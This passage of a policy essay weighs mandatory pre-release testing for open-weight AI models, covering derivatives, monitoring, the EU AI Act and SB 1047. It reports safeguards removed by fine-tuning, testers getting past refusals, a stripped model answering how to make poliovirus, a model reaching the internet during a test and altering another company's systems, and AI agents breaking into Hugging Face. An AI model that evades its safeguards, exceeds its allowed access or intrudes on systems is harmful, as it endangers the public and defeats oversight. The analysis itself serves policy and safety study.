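An examiner can defend failing a model more easily than passing it. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a model that completes a simulated attack has shown it can do so under those conditions. A model that doesn't complete the attack may lack the ability, but the testers may also have used it badly, or it may have held back. A pass therefore means only that the examiner found no sufficient reason to block the release of this version with these safeguards, not that the model is safe.

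The evidence can support a graded rating if the grades are broad. Testers can distinguish a model that sometimes completes a whole network attack from one that never gets past the first few steps. But it would be unfair to give the two versions of Mythos Preview different grades just because one succeeded three times and the other six. METR's figures for Sol would also fit almost any grade on a scale of time horizons. A useful rating would grade ability and safeguards separately and show how many runs each grade is based on.

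A list of conditions fits the evidence best, because it can reflect what the testers did and did not examine. An examiner worried about hacking could let a developer release a model to the public with monitoring, but limit its strongest cyber abilities to vetted customers. The examiner could also require a new test after a major update or before the developer connected the model to more powerful tools, and let the permission expire after six months. A legal limit like Amodei's four risks would make it harder for officials to abuse this flexibility. The developer would also need enough control over the model after release to carry out the conditions.

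## Why open-weight models cannot easily meet a release test

### The "Trojan horse" argument

Sacks made his fullest case against the FINRA idea on the 21 August 2026 episode of *All-In*, where he called it a "Trojan horse". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his argument that the industry would set up a self-regulatory organisation with voluntary standards and testing before release, and that lawmakers would later turn those standards into law. Regulators would then hold open and closed models to the same safety standards, despite the technical differences between them. Open models could not comply, because nobody can centrally monitor them, roll them back or withdraw them after release, and regulators would have them "shut off".

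People who worry about open models accept Sacks's technical premise, though he uses it to argue against the law. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. It concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting and irreversible risk.

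The step from voluntary standards to law is the best supported, because Hassabis wants a compulsory test once the methods are proven. The step to a single standard is less certain. Hassabis would apply his test to both open and closed models, and so would MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a cyber test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to excuse that version from the same tests because of a business decision about distribution.

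The White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary framework. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting to eliminate open competitors, but Kahn reports that Amodei said in August he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

Sacks's conclusion depends on what "the same standard" means. Congress could set one limit on danger, for instance that a model must not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and let developers decide how to stay within it. A harmless open model would pass. Or Congress could write one list of duties with closed models in mind, including a duty to monitor every user. No developer of an open model could comply, however weak the model was. The conclusion follows from such a list, but a limit on danger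 would exclude only the open models that are dangerous without safeguards.

A regulator also could not fully "shut off" models that have already been released. It could only block new releases by developers within its reach and stop American companies from hosting banned models. MacCarthy thinks an ordinary business would then find a banned model about as attractive as anything else on the dark web. That seems right, but ordinary businesses are also the users least likely to do harm with the model.

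### Six duties

A typical release law might require a developer to submit its model, pass a test, fix flaws, monitor users, report incidents and withdraw the model if ordered to.

An open-weight developer can submit a model for testing as easily as any other developer, because it controls the weights until it publishes them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in August. A month earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's model while it was available as a service but not yet for download. Without such an interval, the results come too late to inform the release. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out.

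The main burden of submitting a model is the wait, plus any security the examiner demands. A large company can arrange the secure environment and access logs that the White House framework calls for, but a university laboratory with visiting researchers and shared computers would find it harder. A loose group may not know who should submit the model. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the project that trained the open-weight model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work, but it did not employ most of the participants or own the computer.

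Any model that lacks the dangerous ability can pass. A capable model is more likely to fail if the examiner tests versions that people could make by modifying it. To predict the result before submitting the model, the developer would have to try modifying it too, which takes computing power and, for biological risks, specialists whom few small teams employ.

A developer can fix a flaw by publishing a corrected version. Companies that host the model can switch to that version, so the fix may reach many honest users quickly, but it will not reach anyone who prefers the old one. There may also be no one left to make the fix, for example if a university's researchers moved on when their grant ended.

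Monitoring is the duty open-weight developers are least able to carry out. A developer can monitor the customers of its own service, and a cloud company that offers the model could watch its customers for abuse, but neither can see what happens on a private machine. AISI lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights, because a hospital or law firm can use a model without sending its data to the developer. A duty to monitor every copy would therefore remove a main reason for publishing the weights.

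Vetting people before they download a model is no reliable substitute. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly.

An open-weight developer can report the incidents it hears about. That may be enough if the law requires it only to report what it knows within 72 hours, but a duty to detect incidents would raise the monitoring problem again. Reports would also come late, because the developer would usually learn of an attack from a victim, a researcher or the press.

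Finally, a developer directly controls only its own download page and service, so it may be unable to recall a model after release. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, but copies that other people had uploaded stayed available. The licence can also make recall harder. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the model and has no clause for revoking that permission.

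| Duty | Company | University | Volunteer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | Can comply, but loses some weeks | Can comply, though secure access is hard to arrange | Needs someone to sign for the group; members may already have copies |
| Pass | Can pay to test altered versions first | Often lacks the computing and specialists | Usually needs a sponsor's help |
| Repair | Can publish a new version; private copies may stay unrepaired | The same, while staff and funding last | The same, while enough people still take part |
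| Monitor users | Only on its own service | Rarely runs a service | Rarely runs a service |
| Report incidents | Can report what it learns | Can report what it learns | May have nobody responsible |
| Withdraw | Can stop its own distribution | Can stop its own distribution | Any member may upload another copy |

The companies have the easiest time with every row of the table, which gives some support to Sacks's worry about costs that large laboratories can absorb. But few universities or volunteers train anything near the frontier from scratch, so a frontier law would cover most of them only if they altered a company's model.

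### Who submits a derivative

Alibaba said in 2025 that people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. An examiner with five test teams, each spending 30 days on a review, would need more than 1,600 years to test them all. Most of those derivatives are far from the frontier, and a sensible law would exempt them. Writing an exemption for derivatives of a frontier model is harder, because a change that takes little work can matter a great deal.

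Suppose a strong model passes the release test and its developer publishes the weights. A programmer compresses them so that the model runs on a cheaper machine. This makes the model's abilities available to people who could not run the original, though it adds no new ones. Someone else then merges the compressed model with another company's model. Neither original developer took part in the merger or tested the result.

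A hospital might then train the merged model further on medical questions. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The hospital might therefore release a less safe model than the one it started with and have no reason to suspect it.

If the original developer had to answer for all three changes, it would be responsible for work it could neither foresee nor prevent. If each person who changed the model had to submit it, the examiner would receive a very large number of applications, mostly from people with no legal department. A rule covering only large changes would miss the easiest dangerous one, removing a model's refusals, which MacCarthy says can take minutes.

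### Testing the published model or an altered one

An examiner could try to predict the most dangerous derivative of a model before the original comes out. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

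The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially extend what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study addressed the right question for a model that anyone can change, and OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would try to misuse gpt-oss. But its researchers were judging their own company's product, and they could not test methods not yet invented. Using the comparison with other open models as a rule for release also has a weakness: if each developer may add slightly to the danger already available, many acceptable releases can add up to a large increase that no examiner approved.

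An examiner could no longer assume that an open model was weaker than o3, so the study's comparison with o3 would not justify approving the leading open models of 2026. On Epoch AI's capability index, gpt-oss-120b, the model in the study, scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152. The index measures general ability, so this score does not prove that Kimi K2.6 is dangerous.

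Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. They filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data for some models but not others. They then tried to teach the filtered models this knowledge through further training.

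The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. That was more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training had withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. This is encouraging evidence that an open-weight developer can build in a safeguard that survives substantial tampering.

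However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The experiment also covered small models and specialised knowledge. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software. Developers also have to filter before training begins, so if an examiner found a problem in the final month, adding this safeguard would mean repeating most of the training.

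Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging about safeguards that developers add after training. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but the testers easily got past its refusals.

MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but an examiner would need specialists to judge whether the answer would have worked.

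GLM-5.3 has more safeguards than most earlier open models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But only the trained refusals come with the weights, and users can remove those with further training.

MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, either by training another model on a closed model's answers or by paying to train the closed model further. He concludes that a safeguard being removable is no reason to leave it out. This is a fair argument for requiring refusals in open models, since they still stop casual misuse. It is a weaker argument for treating open and closed models as equally risky, because a closed model's developer can watch for both kinds of attack and close the accounts behind them.

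An examiner should therefore test an open-weight model both as published and after a serious attempt to alter it. Testing only the published version would show what a careless or impatient user would get, but not what a determined one could get. The examiner would also have to say how much effort it put into altering the model, because a bare "pass" would not tell readers how much effort the test assumed an attacker would make. A useful result might read: "After further training on 300 million tokens, the model still could not do this task."

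If Congress set a single limit on danger, this way of testing could give two equally capable models different results. The closed model might pass because of its safeguards, while the open one might fail because people could remove its safeguards. The law would apply the same limit to both, but it would still cap how capable an open model could be. This is the strongest version of Sacks's argument, and it holds even if nobody planned a Trojan horse.

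### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon open models would reach that ceiling depends on how far behind they are. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson put the average gap since January at four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They measured it on Epoch's capability index, where the gap averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about seven points.

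AISI published its comparison of hacking ability in July. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and also ran the models on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Similar closed model | Approximate gap |
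|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI measured an overall gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. CAISI's separate cyber assessment also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. At that time, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models.

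Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models. Even so, the two institutes judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access.

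In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. That was higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored below both on a test of exploiting flaws. These are the developer's own results, and Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. They show that an open model can catch up on one dangerous skill while remaining behind on others, so an average gap across skills may understate the risk.

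The usual figures may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months might therefore be nearer eight. Developers can more easily prepare a model for a test they have seen. But the analysis notes that private testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting could lower the models' scores.

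Interconnects AI criticizes CAISI and Epoch for testing models with simple, standard software, when many customers use a model inside a coding product that the model's developer trained it to work with. The measured gap could therefore differ from the gap those customers notice. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its software to get the best out of them.

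The harm a less capable model can do also depends on the price of running it. AISI estimated that one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only with steps the model could sometimes complete.

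The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, its developer can let selected companies use the model to repair their systems before an open model of similar ability arrives. Four to seven months is long enough to fix many important programs, but probably too short for every hospital and local council to install the fixes. AISI warns that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

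The gap also suggests that open models will soon reach the ceiling. OpenAI relied on safeguards to justify releasing GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model of similar ability should appear by early 2027, and it could not rely on most of those safeguards. An examiner would then have to refuse the model, accept more danger from it than from OpenAI's, or show that better defences had made its abilities less dangerous.

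### The case for openness

A refusal would hinder useful work. Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 analysis by an agency of the US Commerce Department, cites researchers who used an open-weight model to cut the computing needed for some kinds of further training by a factor of ten. That made useful adaptations cheaper, and presumably harmful ones too.

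Outside researchers can also check a developer's claims. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission and often work through a limited connection. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model for as long as they like and publish the results. This testing begins after release, so researchers can warn users and help improve the next model, but they cannot stop the first copies from spreading.

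Openness also helps competition. A start-up can adapt a published model for a fraction of the cost of training one, and cloud companies can compete to run the same model cheaply. Sacks also makes a political case for openness. According to Kahn, Sacks says that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers that open models only partly solve the problem of centralisation, because people still need computing power to train and run them. He is right about training frontier models, but AISI's prices suggest that quite small organisations can afford to run a strong open model.

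Supporters of open models argue that they help defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai says that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, not only to partners chosen by a few closed developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also argues that open models could improve cybersecurity, Benzinga reports, though he expects wider use of AI to increase demand for his company's chips. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the repairs on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one flaw that remains open.

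Open models make their users less dependent on suppliers, and events in 2026 showed this benefit more clearly than any other. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, its customers lost the model overnight, but nobody could have shut down a copy on a customer's own server. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the Fable 5 order partly prompted the British government to begin studying how much the country would suffer if it lost access to the leading American models. Even without a government order, the developer of a closed model can change or retire it while a business still depends on it, whereas a business can keep running an open model unchanged for as long as it wants.

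The permanence that protects these users is also the best argument for testing open models before release. Suppose a flaw causes the same amount of harm every month. If the developer of a closed model fixes it after one month, but people keep using flawed copies of an open model for two years, finding the flaw before release would prevent 24 times as much harm from the open model. The ratio could be much smaller if most users updated their copies, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the flawed version.

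Opponents of a strict test can reply that a refusal also does lasting damage if research moves abroad or companies come to depend on a few suppliers. NTIA adds that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Both objections are strongest against blocking a model that adds little to what people can already download. They are much weaker when a model would be the first to make a dangerous ability available to everyone, because the examiner could reverse a mistaken refusal after some months of lost use, but nobody could reverse a mistaken approval. Once the weights were released, people would keep looking for better ways to alter them for as long as copies survived.

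## Ways to apply mandatory testing to open-weight models

Kimi K3 is a hard case for any testing rule because it is a powerful open-weight model from a developer outside American control. The Chinese start-up Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The table lists the main rules lawmakers could choose and how each would have affected that release.

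| Rule | Effect on Kimi K3 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One standard for all frontier models | Moonshot needs a pass before offering K3 in the US | Moonshot can refuse and publish the weights anyway |
| Threshold by training compute | K3 needs a test only if its training run was large enough | Efficient developers can build strong models below the limit |
| Threshold by company size | Depends on Moonshot's revenue and spending | A small company can release a dangerous model |
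| Exemption below the frontier | K3 might need a test in July, but an equal model might not a few months later | A model gets no safer when a better one appears |
| Staged release | Defenders use K3 before the weights come out | The developer has to cooperate |
| Test of added risk | Examiners compare K3 with models people can already download | Each release raises the baseline for the next |
| Duties on hosts | American platforms offer K3 only if it has passed | Private copies and foreign hosts remain |

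### One standard for all frontier models

Under the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, Moonshot itself would have had to submit K3, since nobody else had the weights before publication. A 30-day review starting on launch day would have ended on 15 August, 19 days after the planned release of the weights.

The examiner would have had mixed evidence. UK AISI and CAISI tested the online version of K3 and published preliminary results on 23 July. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the leading models did it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did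 not stop it from trying. A rule that blocked only models about as capable as the best closed ones would have let K3 through, but a rule against any model that could take over a small, weakly defended network might have stopped it.

Moonshot could have declined to submit K3. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of 10 November 2026, would be even harder to enforce against them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, along with information about its training, for 30 days and possibly 30 more. A Chinese company is unlikely to give an American spy agency an unreleased model, and Beijing could forbid it to do so.

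MacCarthy thinks the United States could use access to its market as leverage, both with foreign developers and in talks with China. The leverage would work best on a company that earns a lot from American customers. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose, although Moonshot also sells access to its models.

Congress could instead require the first American company that offers a foreign model to submit it for testing, much as an importer is responsible for a foreign car. An American cloud company would then have an incentive to get K3 tested. However, it could usually do so only after Moonshot had published the weights, so the test would protect the cloud company's customers but would not prevent the release.

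### Thresholds and the moving frontier

A compute threshold is easy to apply if the developer is honest about its training run. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 3% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Yet Kimi K2.6, a later version with more training, beat OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's capability index.

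K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights in total, according to Caixin Global (2026). If, for illustration, a model of this kind used 100 billion of them for each token, its training would pass the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens, but would need about 167 trillion to pass 10<sup>26</sup>. A model could therefore be near the frontier and still be exempt from an American law with the higher threshold.

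Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes compute an even less reliable guide to capability, because the developer gets some of the benefit of the first model's training without repeating it. A threshold based on company size would exempt a small company regardless of what its model could do. A rule based on both revenue and capability could lighten the duties of small developers without exempting dangerous models.

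A capability threshold would have been most likely to cover K3. The two institutes needed only a week to produce useful preliminary results, so a quick screening test could show which models need a full review. For a model with no online version, the developer would have to run the screening test itself or give an examiner early access.

Much then depends on whether the threshold moves. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and raise the benchmark scores that define it as models improve. This would keep the number of reviews manageable, but it would also exempt models with dangerous capabilities that are no longer new. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee described a new open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An American developer had found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as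 well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By then the best closed models were stronger, so a threshold that followed them might have exempted Zhipu's model.

A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it would cover more developers as training got cheaper, eventually including universities. Congress could reasonably tie the threshold to a specific danger, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and raise it only when defences had improved. An exemption for "non-frontier" models should then depend on whether a model falls below that threshold, not on how far it trails the leading model.

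### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for ordinary general-purpose models and those with "systemic risk". Article 53 requires developers of both kinds to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the documentation requirement but not from the other two requirements.

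This exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. These duties apply to both open and closed models.

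A developer whose training run exceeds the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. This combination would suit an American law too, since a compute threshold would give developers early warning that their models may be covered, and officials could correct the threshold's worst mistakes.

Under the EU AI Act, developers test their own models and do not need government approval before release. The European Commission's AI Office can later evaluate a model, and the Commission can require its withdrawal.

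Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that threshold would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which exceeds the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2. By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars. People who do that would almost never count as new developers, so the original developer has to anticipate what they might do.

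### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a more detailed rule for derivatives. The bill initially covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost over $10 million.

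Below those limits, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept much of the responsibility. The developer had to account for later modifications in its tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

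A programmer who compressed a covered model or a hospital that trained one on medical questions would have spent far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible. That seems fair for cheap, predictable changes, like removing a model's refusals, but less fair when someone used an unforeseen method. In that case, the standard of reasonable care would have given the developer a defence.

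Because developers cannot recall published weights, the bill required them to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives of a covered model that they controlled. An open-weight developer could therefore have complied with the shutdown rule after publication. The harder requirement was to show beforehand that releasing the weights did not create an unreasonable risk.

Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Kimi K2 supports his objection to the compute threshold but doesn't weaken the case for the bill's approach to derivatives, which Congress could combine with a capability threshold.

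### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first as a monitored service, then with fuller access for selected defenders, and finally as published weights. SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up, proposes a similar path in which access widens only when the evidence supports it. A law could require a minimum time at each stage and a new test before the weights are published.

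Two Chinese releases came close to this in the summer of 2026. K3's weights were due 11 days after its launch, and Z.ai waited two weeks, which gave vetted partners time to examine GLM-5.3. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's delay was a temporary safeguard, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models.

Two weeks is enough to find many flaws but often not enough to repair them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and the companies' customers still need time to install the fix. A legal minimum of three months would give defenders a better chance. However, open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and the minimum would use up much of that time.

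The wait would also hurt a developer with little computing power more than a company with its own data centres. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it couldn't meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model, and a mandatory delay would have postponed that.

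Biology is the hardest case for a staged release. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. A short early-access period for vaccine researchers would do little to close that gap, so the final stage might never be justified for a model with this ability.

### Testing only for added risk

An examiner could assess how much danger an open model adds to what people can already download, rather than whether the model is dangerous. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, took much the same approach in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor them by collecting evidence and comparing their risks with those of closed models and existing technology, and to prepare to act if the risks became serious.

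In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that had asked for NTIA's advice. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. In 2026, lawmakers worked on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). CAISI still does some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted, but the government has not published a level of danger at which it would restrict a model.

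An added-risk test of K3 would have first compared it with GLM-5.2. K3's eight-point lead on ExploitBench suggests a modest increase in risk. The network test, "The Last Ones", suggests a more important increase, because the four released models that had completed it in the institutes' earlier tests were all closed. But K3 completed it in only one of ten runs, so an examiner could defend either approving or blocking its release.

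Once K3 was public, the same examiner would have had little reason to block an American model with similar abilities. This is sensible, because blocking the model would prevent an American release but do little to hinder attackers. But it also lets the least cautious developer in the world determine which abilities are allowed in everyone else's models.

SB 1047 contained a partial solution. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, but did not count other covered models among those sources. A developer could therefore have cited a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's equally dangerous model. Congress could similarly fix the baseline at a certain date and change it only after a public review. The drawback is that an examiner might sometimes block an American model that added almost nothing to the real danger.

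### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Regulators could also put duties on the companies that distribute and run models. Platforms like Hugging Face store the weights for people to download, while cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models or rent out the machines to run them. MacCarthy argues that a US ban can cover both kinds of company, so criminals would not necessarily find it easy to get a banned model.

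If K3 had failed a mandatory test, the government could have ordered Hugging Face to remove the model's page and American cloud companies to stop selling access to it. Most businesses would have stopped using it. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people have that much at home, so a hosting ban would limit the use of K3 more than that of a model that runs on a laptop.

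But anyone who had already downloaded K3 could keep running it, rent machines in another country or upload it to a foreign site. They could also rent ordinary AI servers from an American company and load K3 themselves. Renting 18 chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost roughly $36 to $54 an hour. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to check its customers' identities and perhaps inspect what they were running, which would remove some of the privacy that makes open models useful.

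Derivatives would be harder to find than exact copies. A platform can recognise an exact copy from a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. To find a derivative, the platform would need to compare the models' weights or behaviour, and a heavily altered copy might still go undetected. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The coding company Anysphere, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American start-up's improved version of a Chinese model, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

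MacCarthy compares his proposal with bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. Guns are a weak comparison because, unlike model weights, they can't be copied in minutes. Copyright is closer, and enforcement has pushed most businesses towards legal copies without eliminating piracy. Bans on child sexual abuse images also cover possession, and Congress would probably have to go that far to stop an American company from quietly running K3 on its own servers. Publishing or sharing weights may count as protected speech.

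Duties for hosts could help even without a ban. A cloud company could run K3 with filters that Moonshot hadn't included, watch for signs of an attack and report incidents. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A host could have noticed such an attack if the hackers were renting the model from it, but not if they were running a private copy.

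Rules that are too strict also carry a risk. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the large cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Those providers would be less likely to monitor anything.

### Amodei's paper and Nvidia's letter

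K3 also started a political dispute over Chinese models. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that sanctions were possible if officials confirmed the theft. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

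In a letter on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged the government not to restrict open models, arguing that openness spreads the benefits of AI, strengthens competition and may be one of the best ways to make AI safe. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Caixin Global reported that it went from 25 organisations to 132 signatories in four days, including OpenAI.

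Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models*, published by Anthropic on 27 July, that the company had never advocated banning open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so banning American businesses from using open models would not help.

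His second fear was misuse and models that don't behave as intended. He accepted that open models may carry more of this risk, but again thought a ban on American businesses would target the wrong people, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

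Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about who benefits from wide access. The signatories say defenders benefit, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to, especially in biology, and wants models tested before release to settle the question. A test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but it can't easily show how quickly hospitals will install security patches or governments will distribute a vaccine, so the examiner would still have to make a judgment about defenders.

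The letter's supporters have a good example from cybersecurity. According to the Atlantic Council, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had refused to help. The example shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it is much less relevant to biology, where defenders can't fix a weakness by changing a few lines of code.

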